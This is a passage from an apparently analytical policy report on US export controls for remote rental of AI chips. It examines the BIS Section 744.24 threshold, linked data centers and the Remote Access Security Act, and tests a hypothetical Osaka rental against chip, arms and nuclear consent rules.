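| 758 H100s | 12,006,720 | Yes |
| Four GB200 racks (288 chips) | 11,520,000 | No |
| Five GB200 racks (360 chips) | 14,400,000 | Yes |
| INF Tech's 32 racks (2,304 chips) | 92,160,000 | Yes, by a factor of 7.7 |

The exact cut-off depends on the chip model, since Nvidia also sells slower versions of the H100. Tencent would have passed the threshold with about 2 per cent of Datasection's 15,000 chips.

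This is a low limit by the standards of advanced training. The AI Diffusion Rule had restricted some rentals for training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 300 Blackwell chips would need more than ten years to finish such a run. But BIS is also concerned about "running" advanced models, which takes far less hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, occupies about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, so one GB200 rack can hold several copies.

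TPP measures speed, so a threshold in TPP does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Renting 400 Blackwell chips for a weekend exceeds the threshold, but renting 250 for five years does not.

The rule is less clear about whether operators must combine different customers' computing power. In its introduction, BIS refers to supplying "an entity", in the singular, whereas Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 Blackwell chips in one building, each has 4 million TPP and together they have 40 million. A cautious operator would use the combined figure. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for calculating totals to be among the main subjects of public comment.

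### Linked data centers

The 12 million TPP limit also applies across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites connected to work as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. For example, if three linked sites in Malaysia each give the same Shanghai company remote access to 200 Blackwell chips, each site provides only 8 million TPP, but together they provide 24 million and need a licence.

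An operator could cut the links between its sites, but this would make them much less useful for training. Chips that train one model must exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections. A finished model is easier to run across separate sites, because each user's request can go to a different copy. A Chinese company might therefore run a chatbot from several unconnected sites, each below the threshold. BIS could still argue that the sites were linked if the company sent users to whichever site was least busy, because the definition includes balancing workloads.

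Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 or Macau customers from the rest. This would at least make the total easier to count.

### Changes of use after delivery

Earlier rules generally missed Chinese tenants, whether they signed up before the chips arrived, as INF Tech did, or afterwards.

When a tenant is lined up before the chips are sold, section 744.24 applies to the sale itself. Aivres found INF Tech as the customer, so it knew who would use the racks. When the tenant comes later, BIS puts the duty to get a licence on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". If Indosat had bought its racks to serve Indonesian banks and two years later leased 400 of the chips to INF Tech, Indosat would need the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies whether or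 not the company holding the chips took part in the original purchase, so it also covers somebody who buys a data center second-hand.

BIS also removed the de minimis exemption for foreign-made products with little American content. Suppose a Malaysian company builds a data-center module worth $40 million, including $8 million of American-made servers. The American share is 20 per cent, below the usual limit of 25, so the module would normally fall outside the regulations. Under the new rule, a company that resells it knowing that it will supply a Chinese customer above the threshold needs a licence for the servers. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

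### Licence review and recommendation systems

BIS will review applications case by case, without a stated presumption for or against approval. It is stricter about purchases. A Chinese company that wants to buy Blackwell chips for a subsidiary in Jakarta faces a presumption of denial, but an Indonesian operator that wants to rent the same chips to that subsidiary does not. One reason for the difference is that the operator keeps the hardware and can disconnect the customer. Another is that BIS can attach conditions to the operator's licence. But the company may get the same trained model whether it buys or rents.

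BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the licence requirement because they "do not pose the same national security threat". These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media company plays next. Some of the world's largest online retailers and social media companies are Chinese, so the exemption could cover a great deal of computing power.

The exemption is harder for an operator to apply than the rest of the rule because it depends on what the customer runs on the chips. The rest of the rule depends mainly on who the customer is. A retailer can run its recommendation system and its general-purpose language model on the same rack at different times, and many recommendation systems now use language models to interpret what shoppers write. An operator that does not monitor its customers' work would have to rely on a promise in the rental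 contract.

### Ninety days for existing suppliers

Some data centers were already supplying D:5 or Macau customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

A separate 30-day clause protects qualifying shipments that were already on their way. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives 21 December as the last day for these to arrive. This clause helps sellers, while the longer period helps operators whose servers are already installed and rented out.

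### The five-country requirement

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia without a licence for each order, while its Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The exemption does not cover Section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence if it knows it will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer.

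Aivres would now need a licence for the Indosat sale under both parts of the rule. It would have to apply even if it knew nothing about INF Tech, and BIS could then ask who the tenants were.

### A licence for the hardware

The licence under Section 744.24 is for moving a chip or changing its use. The rental matters because it makes a licence necessary for a transaction that would not otherwise need one. The government did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, although AIAIAI.FYI reports that it did. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the scope of the older view of cloud services but does not "entirely upend" that view.

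This design uses a power that BIS clearly has. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* traces the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent to Section 744.23 of the EAR, and gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in a third country. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of that requirement, which depends on who will receive the chip. The new control depends instead on whom the recipient will serve.

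The rule also leaves gaps. It does not cover rentals below the threshold or rentals of Chinese-made chips that are not subject to the EAR. The largest gap is probably inside the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so Section 744.24 does not apply if a company in Shanghai rents it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may even build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

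### Whether an operator who ships nothing makes a transfer

The rule leaves little to dispute about new shipments. A rack that Aivres sends to Jakarta crosses a border, and BIS has long restricted exports based on what the recipient will do with them. Chips already abroad are a harder case, because BIS now treats a Jakarta operator that accepts a Chinese tenant as making a transfer, even though the operator neither moves the chips nor hands them over.

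BIS can point out that its definition of an in-country transfer covers a change of end use or end user even if nothing moves. A data center that stops serving Indonesian banks and starts training models for a Shanghai company has changed the end use of its chips, in the ordinary sense of the term. BIS had already taken this view of weapons and military-intelligence work in its May 2025 guidance.

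Section 744.24 also resolves the practical objection that every new customer would then mean a new transfer. Under the new rule, only a change from a permitted use to supplying D:5 or Macau customers above the threshold counts. An operator rarely makes that change and can foresee it.

Operators can reasonably reply that their end use is still renting out computing power, whoever the tenant is, and that a tenant in Shanghai never receives the chip. BIS also told the industry for nearly eighteen years that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its rules. BIS can change that position, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

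Some members of Congress think BIS lacked this power. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), McCormick said that people could train AI models on controlled chips and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". An operator's lawyers would quote this, but McCormick was promoting a bill and had a reason to describe existing law as inadequate. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, is more careful. It says that BIS does not interpret its authority to cover cloud services and that the bill would make that authority clear.

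BIS seems to have the better argument about an operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant after 19 November, because the use of the chips changes while the rule is in force. Its argument is much weaker for an operator that already had such a tenant. That operator neither ships chips nor changes how they are used after the rule takes effect, so even on BIS's reading it is hard to find a transfer that needs a licence. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with restrictions on future exports, which it can impose without first proving that they broke the law.

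A court may not settle the matter soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency's decisions. The question might come up only when an operator contests a penalty, and few operators would do that while waiting for their next delivery of Nvidia chips.

### Earlier rentals

BIS also made assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-center deployments used remotely by D:5 or Macau customers, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If those deployments already needed a licence, the companies that supplied them could face penalties. Otherwise, renting large clusters to Chinese companies was generally lawful until November 2026, as the lawyers told the Wall Street Journal in the Indosat case.

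BIS could base an argument on the word "for". In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that the 2023 requirement covered chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. Indosat bought its racks only after INF Tech had signed a contract, so there is some basis for saying that the racks were for INF Tech. The argument would be much weaker for a general cloud company that bought its chips first and found Chinese tenants later.

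On the other hand, the chips were going to Indosat, which kept them, and the 2009 opinion was still in place. The government also calls Section 744.24 a "new" control. If the 2023 requirement had already covered a sale like Aivres's, the new section would have added much less, and companies could fairly ask why BIS had not told them.

The May guidance also offers operators little reassurance. In that guidance, BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using chips they already had, but only if their other activities were consistent with the EAR. Holland & Knight notes that the guidance did not define "bona fide operator". An operator that wants to rely on the guidance may therefore first have to show that its rentals were lawful, which is the point in dispute.

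### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could end much of this dispute by giving BIS express authority over remote access. Republican Representative Mike Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, with Democrat Jasmine Crockett as co-lead. McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the House passed its bill the next month by 369 votes to 22. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, lists further supporters from both parties.

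The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS control remote access alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It would not itself ban any rental. According to McCormick's office, the Commerce Department could require a licence when a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips overseas, if it decided the access was a national security risk. Examples of such risks in the Senate text include training AI models that enable weapons of mass destruction or can evade human oversight, and surveillance that undermines human rights.

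| | Section 744.24 | Senate version of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS can license | Moving chips or changing their use | Remote access itself |
| Items covered | Advanced chips and servers, related software and technology | Anything on the Commerce Control List |
| Customers covered | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and entities located there, based there or under their jurisdiction |
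| Minimum size | More than 12,000,000 TPP | For BIS to decide |

The Senate version includes Hong Kong and Macau as well as the four countries, but it leaves out most of Group D:5, which Johnson puts at more than 20 countries. It also has no ultimate-parent test, unlike Section 744.24. If a Shanghai company rents chips through a Singapore subsidiary, BIS would have to show that the subsidiary was subject to Chinese jurisdiction. BIS would therefore still need the hardware rule for some customers after the Act passed.

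IAPS criticizes the Senate version for covering only infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents the machines and installs its own programs. A Chinese company could still train a model through a platform service, in which the cloud provider manages the machines and supplies ready-made tools, and the customer brings its data and instructions. IAPS recommends adding platform services, including any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

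The House text seems to go further and include software as a service, meaning finished programs used over the internet. IAPS points out that this would let BIS control access to American AI models as well as chips. The Commerce Secretary has already told Anthropic, an American AI developer, in a letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter was based on rules about military intelligence and defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country. It was unclear whether that included letting a foreigner type questions to a model that stayed on an American server. Anthropic shut off access, so it apparently took the letter to cover remote use.

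IAPS doesn't treat this as a reason to leave software out. It argues that Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not control, which would be better than having officials stretch rules written for another purpose. However, a broad definition risks giving the executive branch power over ordinary online software unrelated to AI. IAPS would limit that risk by confining the Act to items on the Commerce Control List.

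The Act had not become law by early December 2026. On 12 November, in another SemiAnalysis article, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) thought the Act or something similar would probably move forward, partly because Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. On 4 December, with Huang back in the job, Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act as on its way. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. If the Senate passes its own text, the House must agree to the changes before then.

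The Act would help BIS most in cases where no hardware moves. BIS could require a licence from an operator whose Chinese customer began renting chips before November 2026, without having to identify a transfer. The Senate's definition does not require the chips to be abroad, so it could apply to a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. BIS could also control remote use of other listed items, such as chip-design software.

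### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about whether BIS can enforce the rule, what it will cost companies, and how officials chose the five countries.

Enforcement depends heavily on operators' records, and a Chinese company can rent compute through a newly formed firm whose owners are hard to trace. In response, the government puts the burden on companies and says it will watch for host countries that tolerate evasion. It may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on those countries, and it could also add foreign companies to the Entity List.

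The low threshold also helps, because very large rentals are hard to disguise as small ones. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 per cent. To stay below 758 H100s per data center, they would have to spread those rentals across almost 900 unconnected sites.

Smuggling is a separate problem. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They cite trade statistics in which China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. They acknowledge that part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and that the figures include ordinary servers. But servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian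 figures cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests AI hardware. Section 744.24 does little about chips smuggled into China, but the five-country requirement at least makes the seller apply before a chip reaches Malaysia.

Those prices support the choice of Indonesia and Malaysia, and US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips. The prices do not explain why Brazil is listed. Smugglers can also move to a sixth country, which seems to be why the Commerce Secretary can add countries. The list matters less for rentals because Section 744.24 applies worldwide. Japan is not on the list, for example, but a supplier to the Japanese company Datasection now needs a licence if it knows its chips will serve Tencent.

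The exemption for American companies is harder to defend to the countries concerned. An honest Malaysian operator must wait for a licence that an American competitor nearby does not need. BIS could reply that it can investigate and punish a company in the United States much more easily, and that suppliers must report these shipments. Even so, the rule gives American cloud companies an advantage that depends little on how carefully they check their customers.

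### First effects

The first reported effects came from companies, before BIS had time to decide many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that the server makers Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that they cannot deliver existing orders. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold.

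The shipments probably stopped more because of the five-country requirement than because of Section 744.24, since buyers without Chinese tenants are affected too. Congress was also pressing Nvidia about smuggling that month, so the company might have become more cautious without any new rule.

Data-center operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. In the five countries, the licence requirement also covers domestic transfers, so a Malaysian operator needs a licence to sell its racks to another Malaysian company. American companies are exempt, so they are the easiest buyers and can probably bargain for a low price.

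SemiAnalysis also produced the largest cost estimate. It tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may resume if BIS grants licences, so the figure may overstate the permanent loss. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the rule's incentives, since a company can run a model across small, separate sites much more easily than it can train one that way.

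## One compute rental tested under all three sets of rules

The following case is invented. In 2024 a Japanese operator bought 1,000 H100-class chips for a data center in Osaka. It rents all of them for six months to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shenzhen. The chips stay in Osaka throughout, while the customer trains an AI model, downloads the weights and leaves.

The chips have 15,840 TPP each and 15.84 million TPP in total, about a third above the limit in Section 744.24 of the EAR. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 180 days, they would perform about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a sixteenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model.

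### Under the chip rules

Before 19 November 2026 the operator needed no licence for this rental. Under the 2009 advisory opinion, supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR, and the May 2025 guidance applied only if somebody knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The operator would have needed a licence to sell the same chips to the Singapore company, but according to Hogan Lovells that requirement applies to items "destined for" a company with a Chinese parent. These chips were destined for the operator, which bought them two years before it met the customer.

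Since November the result depends on when the rental starts:

- *1 December 2026.* The operator needs a licence before the customer logs in, because it is changing the use of chips it already has.
- *1 October 2026.* The rental was running when the rule took effect, so the operator has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. By then the customer has had 139 of its 182 days.
- *1 August 2026.* The rental ends on 31 January 2027, before the deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposes the 90-day duty on a data center that "wishes to continue", so this operator can apparently let the contract run out without a licence.

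An operator that keeps such a tenant may also have trouble expanding. Morrison Foerster describes the licence requirement as depending on whom the data center serves. One large Chinese tenant therefore affects every later delivery to the building, including chips meant for Japanese universities.

The customer can take its model home in all three versions. BIS removed the control on model weights in November, and this model would have been too small to be covered anyway. If the operator needs a licence, BIS could require that the weights stay with named users as a condition, as it did in January 2026 for chips going to China.

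### Under the wording for arms

Section 3 of the AECA binds governments, so suppose that the Japanese government had bought the chips as arms and ran the data center itself. Japan would have promised not to transfer title or possession, and the Singapore customer gets neither. Japan would also have promised to use the chips only for the purposes the United States supplied them for. Renting computing time to a foreign company would break that promise if the sale documents described a national research computer, but probably not if they described a commercial cloud.

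If Japan had received the same chips as military aid, it would have promised not to let outsiders use them without American consent, so the rental would clearly need that consent.

Under the ITAR, a private operator would have bought the chips with an export licence naming the end user and the end use. If the licence named Japanese universities, the operator would need the State Department's approval to rent to a tenant from Singapore. The operator might argue that it had not lent the chips, since it kept the racks, but that would not excuse a departure from the end use named in the licence.

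Approval would be unlikely, because the United States would have to be willing to supply the customer directly, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to sales of advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. However, the H100 falls within the limits that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of exports to China, so the parent in Shenzhen would have a better chance of getting the chips than its subsidiary.

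Congress might also have a say. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for its newer racks. Even at half that price, 1,000 chips treated as major defense equipment would exceed the $14 million threshold for certification to Congress.

None of this would cover the model, because a trained model contains no part of the chip.

### Under the wording of a 123 agreement

The nearest nuclear counterpart to this rental is an irradiation service. A customer sends uranium to a reactor, the owner irradiates it, and the customer gets it back with some plutonium inside. If the reactor came from the United States, the plutonium is US-obligated, even though the customer owned the uranium throughout. The customer needs no US consent to have the uranium irradiated, but Japan needs US consent to send the plutonium abroad.

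If a 123 agreement's wording applied to chips, the Singapore company could log in and train its model, but Japan would have to obtain American approval before the weights left the country. The company's parent in Shenzhen would matter when the United States decided whether to approve, but Japan would have to ask even if there were no such parent, because the agreement requires approval for a transfer to any foreign country. The Energy Department would handle the request under Section 131.

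The parties would ask first, because a customer would be foolish to pay for six months of computing without knowing the answer. Japan would probably seek advance consent for the whole building, much as it did for its reprocessing plants. The bigger practical difficulty is that the customer can copy the weights to Singapore overnight, whereas spent fuel crosses the sea in casks weighing many tonnes, on ships that officials can watch.

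### Changing one fact at a time

With 700 chips the total falls to 11.09 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence. The customer can still train the same model by renting for eight and a half months instead of six. If the operator also rents 100 chips to another Chinese company, the two customers together have 12.67 million TPP, and the operator may need a licence if BIS counts them together. In its press release, BIS described its aim as aligning remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of chips, but a seller needs a licence to ship this customer even one H100. Arms and nuclear law have no similar minimum below which consent is unnecessary. Their thresholds, in dollars and in grams of plutonium, mainly determine how much scrutiny a request gets.

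If the operator splits the 1,000 chips between Osaka and Sapporo, each site provides 7.92 million TPP. If the sites are linked, BIS counts 15.84 million and the operator needs a licence. Training one model on all 1,000 chips requires linking them. A customer content with two smaller models could use two unlinked sites, and the operator would need no licence.

The requirement still applies if the rental goes through a reseller in Tokyo, because Section 744.24 covers indirect access, but the operator's knowledge becomes harder to prove. If the operator honestly believes that the reseller serves Japanese banks, it has not broken the rule. The reseller knows the truth but owns no chips, and BIS would have to show that the reseller was the "other party making the transfer". Arms law handles this better because each new recipient of a significant weapon has to sign its own promise not to pass it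 on.

A British customer with no Chinese parent needs no licence under Section 744.24, whatever the size of the rental. Under the nuclear wording, Japan would still have to ask before the model went to Britain, unless the United States had put Britain on an approved list. Under the arms rules, a British tenant could also count as a new end user, though officials would probably agree and the waiting period in Congress would be 15 days instead of 30. The chip rule also would not stop the British company from selling a copy of the model to Shenzhen, though another control might.

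If the Singapore company uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, BIS requires no licence. Under the nuclear and arms rules, a harmless purpose does not exempt a buyer from needing consent. A Japanese utility, for example, needs consent to reprocess American fuel even if all the plutonium goes back into a power station.

The hardest case is a customer that receives only a model's outputs. If the customer runs its own model on the 1,000 chips and downloads the answers, the operator still needs a licence, because the customer has access to the computing power and the BIS rule covers running models as well as training them. If the customer sends questions to a model that belongs to the operator, it is less clear whether a licence is needed. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, and BIS could say that chips answering one customer's questions all day supply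 computing power for that customer. The operator could reply that it sells finished software and gives no access to compute. A 123 agreement would not cover the outputs in either case, just as it does not cover the electricity from a reactor, which the owner can sell to anyone without American consent.

### The five questions answered

| | Nuclear material | Arms | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the right attach to? | Material, reactors and secret data | Weapons, parts, technical data and services | Chips, servers, related software and technology |
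| Which act triggers it? | Retransfer, reprocessing, enrichment, some storage | A change of title, possession or purpose; in commercial sales, of end user or end use | Export, re-export or in-country transfer, including a change to large-scale supply of D:5 or Macau customers |
| Who decides, and by what test? | Energy, with State's concurrence; no harm to common defence and security, and sometimes timely warning | State; whether the United States would supply the recipient itself | BIS; case by case for rentals, under a policy it can rewrite |
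| Does it reach what the goods produce? | Yes, plutonium and other weapon-usable material | Not generally, though American parts stay controlled inside foreign weapons | Not model weights, unless a licence condition covers them |
| How does the supplier see a breach, and what can it do? | IAEA inspections and partners' accounts; an end to exports, and sometimes a right of return | Serial-number checks; loss of credits or further sales | Operators' records and site visits; fines, blacklisting, no more chips |

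The basic case depends on whether a rule covers possession or use, because the customer in Osaka never possesses the chips. BIS dealt with this in November by treating the customer as part of the operator's end use. That works for a large tenant, but it makes the rule depend on the operator's customer list, which changes far more often than the ownership of its racks.

Who has to enforce an obligation depends on where it comes from. Under a 123 agreement, a Japanese company that sent plutonium abroad without approval would put its own government in breach, so the government has a reason to prevent it. Japan has made no such promise about rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to create a similar incentive by threatening countries that tolerate evasion, for example with a lower status in the US export control system. Even so, Japanese law or a customer's contract could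 forbid an honest operator from handing over the records BIS expects.

Whether the rules cover the product matters most after the customer leaves. Under the nuclear wording, the United States would keep a say over each later transfer of the model, including the British company's sale to Shenzhen. Under the current chip rule, US influence ends when the rental ends, unless a licence provides otherwise.

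### Timely warning for a training run

Section 131's test of timely warning can be adapted to a customer that hides its Chinese parent. Training time takes the place of conversion time, and the time needed to cut off access takes the place of diplomatic reaction time:

warning time = training time − detection time

The warning is timely if it is longer than the cut-off time.

The figures below assume that the operator's reports reveal the true owner and that the customer starts the day after a report, so detection takes one full reporting interval. They also assume that BIS needs 14 days to check the report and get the operator to disconnect the customer. The model in the Osaka case takes 1,000 chips × 180 days, or 180,000 chip-days. The figures assume that more chips shorten the work in proportion, which is a little optimistic.

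| H100-class chips | Training time | Warning with six-monthly reports | Warning with monthly reports | Warning with daily reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 days | None | 150 days | 179 days |
| 4,000 | 45 days | None | 15 days | 44 days |
| 10,000 | 18 days | None | None | 17 days |
| 38,000 | 4.7 days | None | None | 3.7 days |

The last row is about the size of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. Six-monthly reports, which BIS required in its 2024 data-center programme, give no warning even for the smallest cluster. In general, the warning is timely only if

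number of chips < 180,000 ÷ (reporting interval + cut-off time)

The limit is about 4,090 chips (180,000 ÷ 44) with monthly reports and 12,000 with daily reports. A regulator that wants to permit larger rentals therefore needs more frequent reports, a faster way to disconnect customers, or both.

The substitution makes the supplier's position look better than it is in some ways. Inspectors can discover a diversion of plutonium because material is missing, but a forbidden training run removes nothing from the data center. A report that names a shell company in Singapore may reveal nothing, in which case detection time has no upper limit. The customer can also shorten the training by renting more chips, whereas a government converting plutonium is less able to speed up the chemistry.

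Unlike a half-built bomb, a half-trained model may already be useful. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a customer disconnected on day 150 can finish the work elsewhere. The nuclear formula counts everything before completion as time gained, but for a model much of that time is already lost.

The rental is easier to stop quickly. If the operator is willing, it can disconnect a customer within minutes, and the training stops at once. In a nuclear case, how quickly Washington can act depends on persuading the foreign government that holds the material.

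### What a consent clause would have to specify

American officials have already written most of the necessary provisions, but in separate rules. A clause in the Osaka operator's supply contract or licence would need to settle at least six points.

1. *Covered customers.* A test based on headquarters and ultimate parent catches the Singapore subsidiary, while one based on the customer's own address misses it. The clause should also say what happens with a joint venture or a one-third Chinese stake.

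2. *Threshold.* A limit in TPP ignores time, which is why 700 chips for eight and a half months escape. A second limit could count TPP multiplied by days. At 12 million TPP for 180 days, that would be 2.16 billion TPP-days, and the 700-chip rental would exceed it by about a third. The clause also has to say whether unrelated customers count together.

3. *Resale and type of service.* Every reseller should accept the same terms and name its own customers. The certificate in the AI Diffusion Rule is a warning about drafting. Hogan Lovells summarised it as barring transfers outside the listed countries, "including through" rented infrastructure, but its rental clause applied only to training the largest models. A clause also needs to cover managed training services.

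4. *Products.* The parties have to decide whether the clause covers final weights only, or also saved copies from during training and later models built from them. They also need to say whether the customer may publish the model, a point that the January 2026 conditions leave open.

5. *Records.* The clause could borrow the identity checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires of buyers in China. For timely warning, the operator would also have to record how many chips each customer uses and report at an interval short enough for the size of its cluster.

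6. *Suspension.* The clause should name the official who can order a customer disconnected, the grounds and the deadline. It should allow a short emergency suspension on suspicion and require better evidence for a longer one. Under the Japanese and Euratom agreements, the United States can suspend consent only in extreme cases, which would be too slow for a training run of 18 days. The clause should also say whether it survives if BIS later drops the licence requirement for Japan.

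### Proposals and objections

Few published proposals go into this much detail. The wording that IAPS recommends for the Remote Access Security Act would authorize BIS to write a clause without specifying its terms.

In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, Hussain (2026) proposes conditions between governments. The United States and the United Arab Emirates had a preliminary agreement for about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Under Hussain's proposal, the Emirates would accept location trackers and report on the chips' status from one shipment to the next, and the size of later shipments would depend on compliance. The two governments would judge compliance by how often chips were diverted and when.

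This approach suits repeated shipments, because a supplier can respond to a problem without proving a breach in court. But a tracker in an Osaka rack would have reported the correct address for the whole six months. A record of past diversions also includes only the ones somebody discovered, so an operator that hides them well would receive more chips. For rentals, the reports would have to include customers' names and how much computing each one used.

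Critics of such clauses doubt that operators can know enough to comply. Before BIS published its rule, the technology blog Gear Live asked how a data-center operator in Thailand was supposed to know who was behind a Singaporean intermediary. The objection is fair for a small account opened with a credit card. But a customer that wants 1,000 chips for six months has to negotiate a contract, and the operator can demand ownership documents before signing. A determined customer can forge these documents or use a nominee, so the checks will stop careless evasion more reliably than planned evasion.

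Overbreadth, which IAPS also raised about the bill, is a more serious problem if the clause covers finished software. A high threshold helps, because hardly any ordinary software customers keep hundreds of advanced chips running. It would not settle whether the clause covers a customer who buys only a model's answers, so the drafters should specify whether it does.

Chip makers worry that controls will reduce demand. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2026) opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require security mechanisms on chips. It calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and fears that they would undermine trust in American technology. A rental clause doesn't need such mechanisms, because the operator's login and billing records show who used which chips. But buyers who dislike the clause's conditions may still look for another supplier, as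 Swiss arms makers have already found.

Customers can also look for another location. The Singapore company could still rent 1,000 chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under Section 744.24. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) described American controls as "no longer limited by geography" after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill has not become law. A Japanese operator that had just lost the contract could reasonably object to the Virginia rental. The United States could respond by having American operators put the same clause in their contracts, but BIS would probably need the bill to become law before it could require this.
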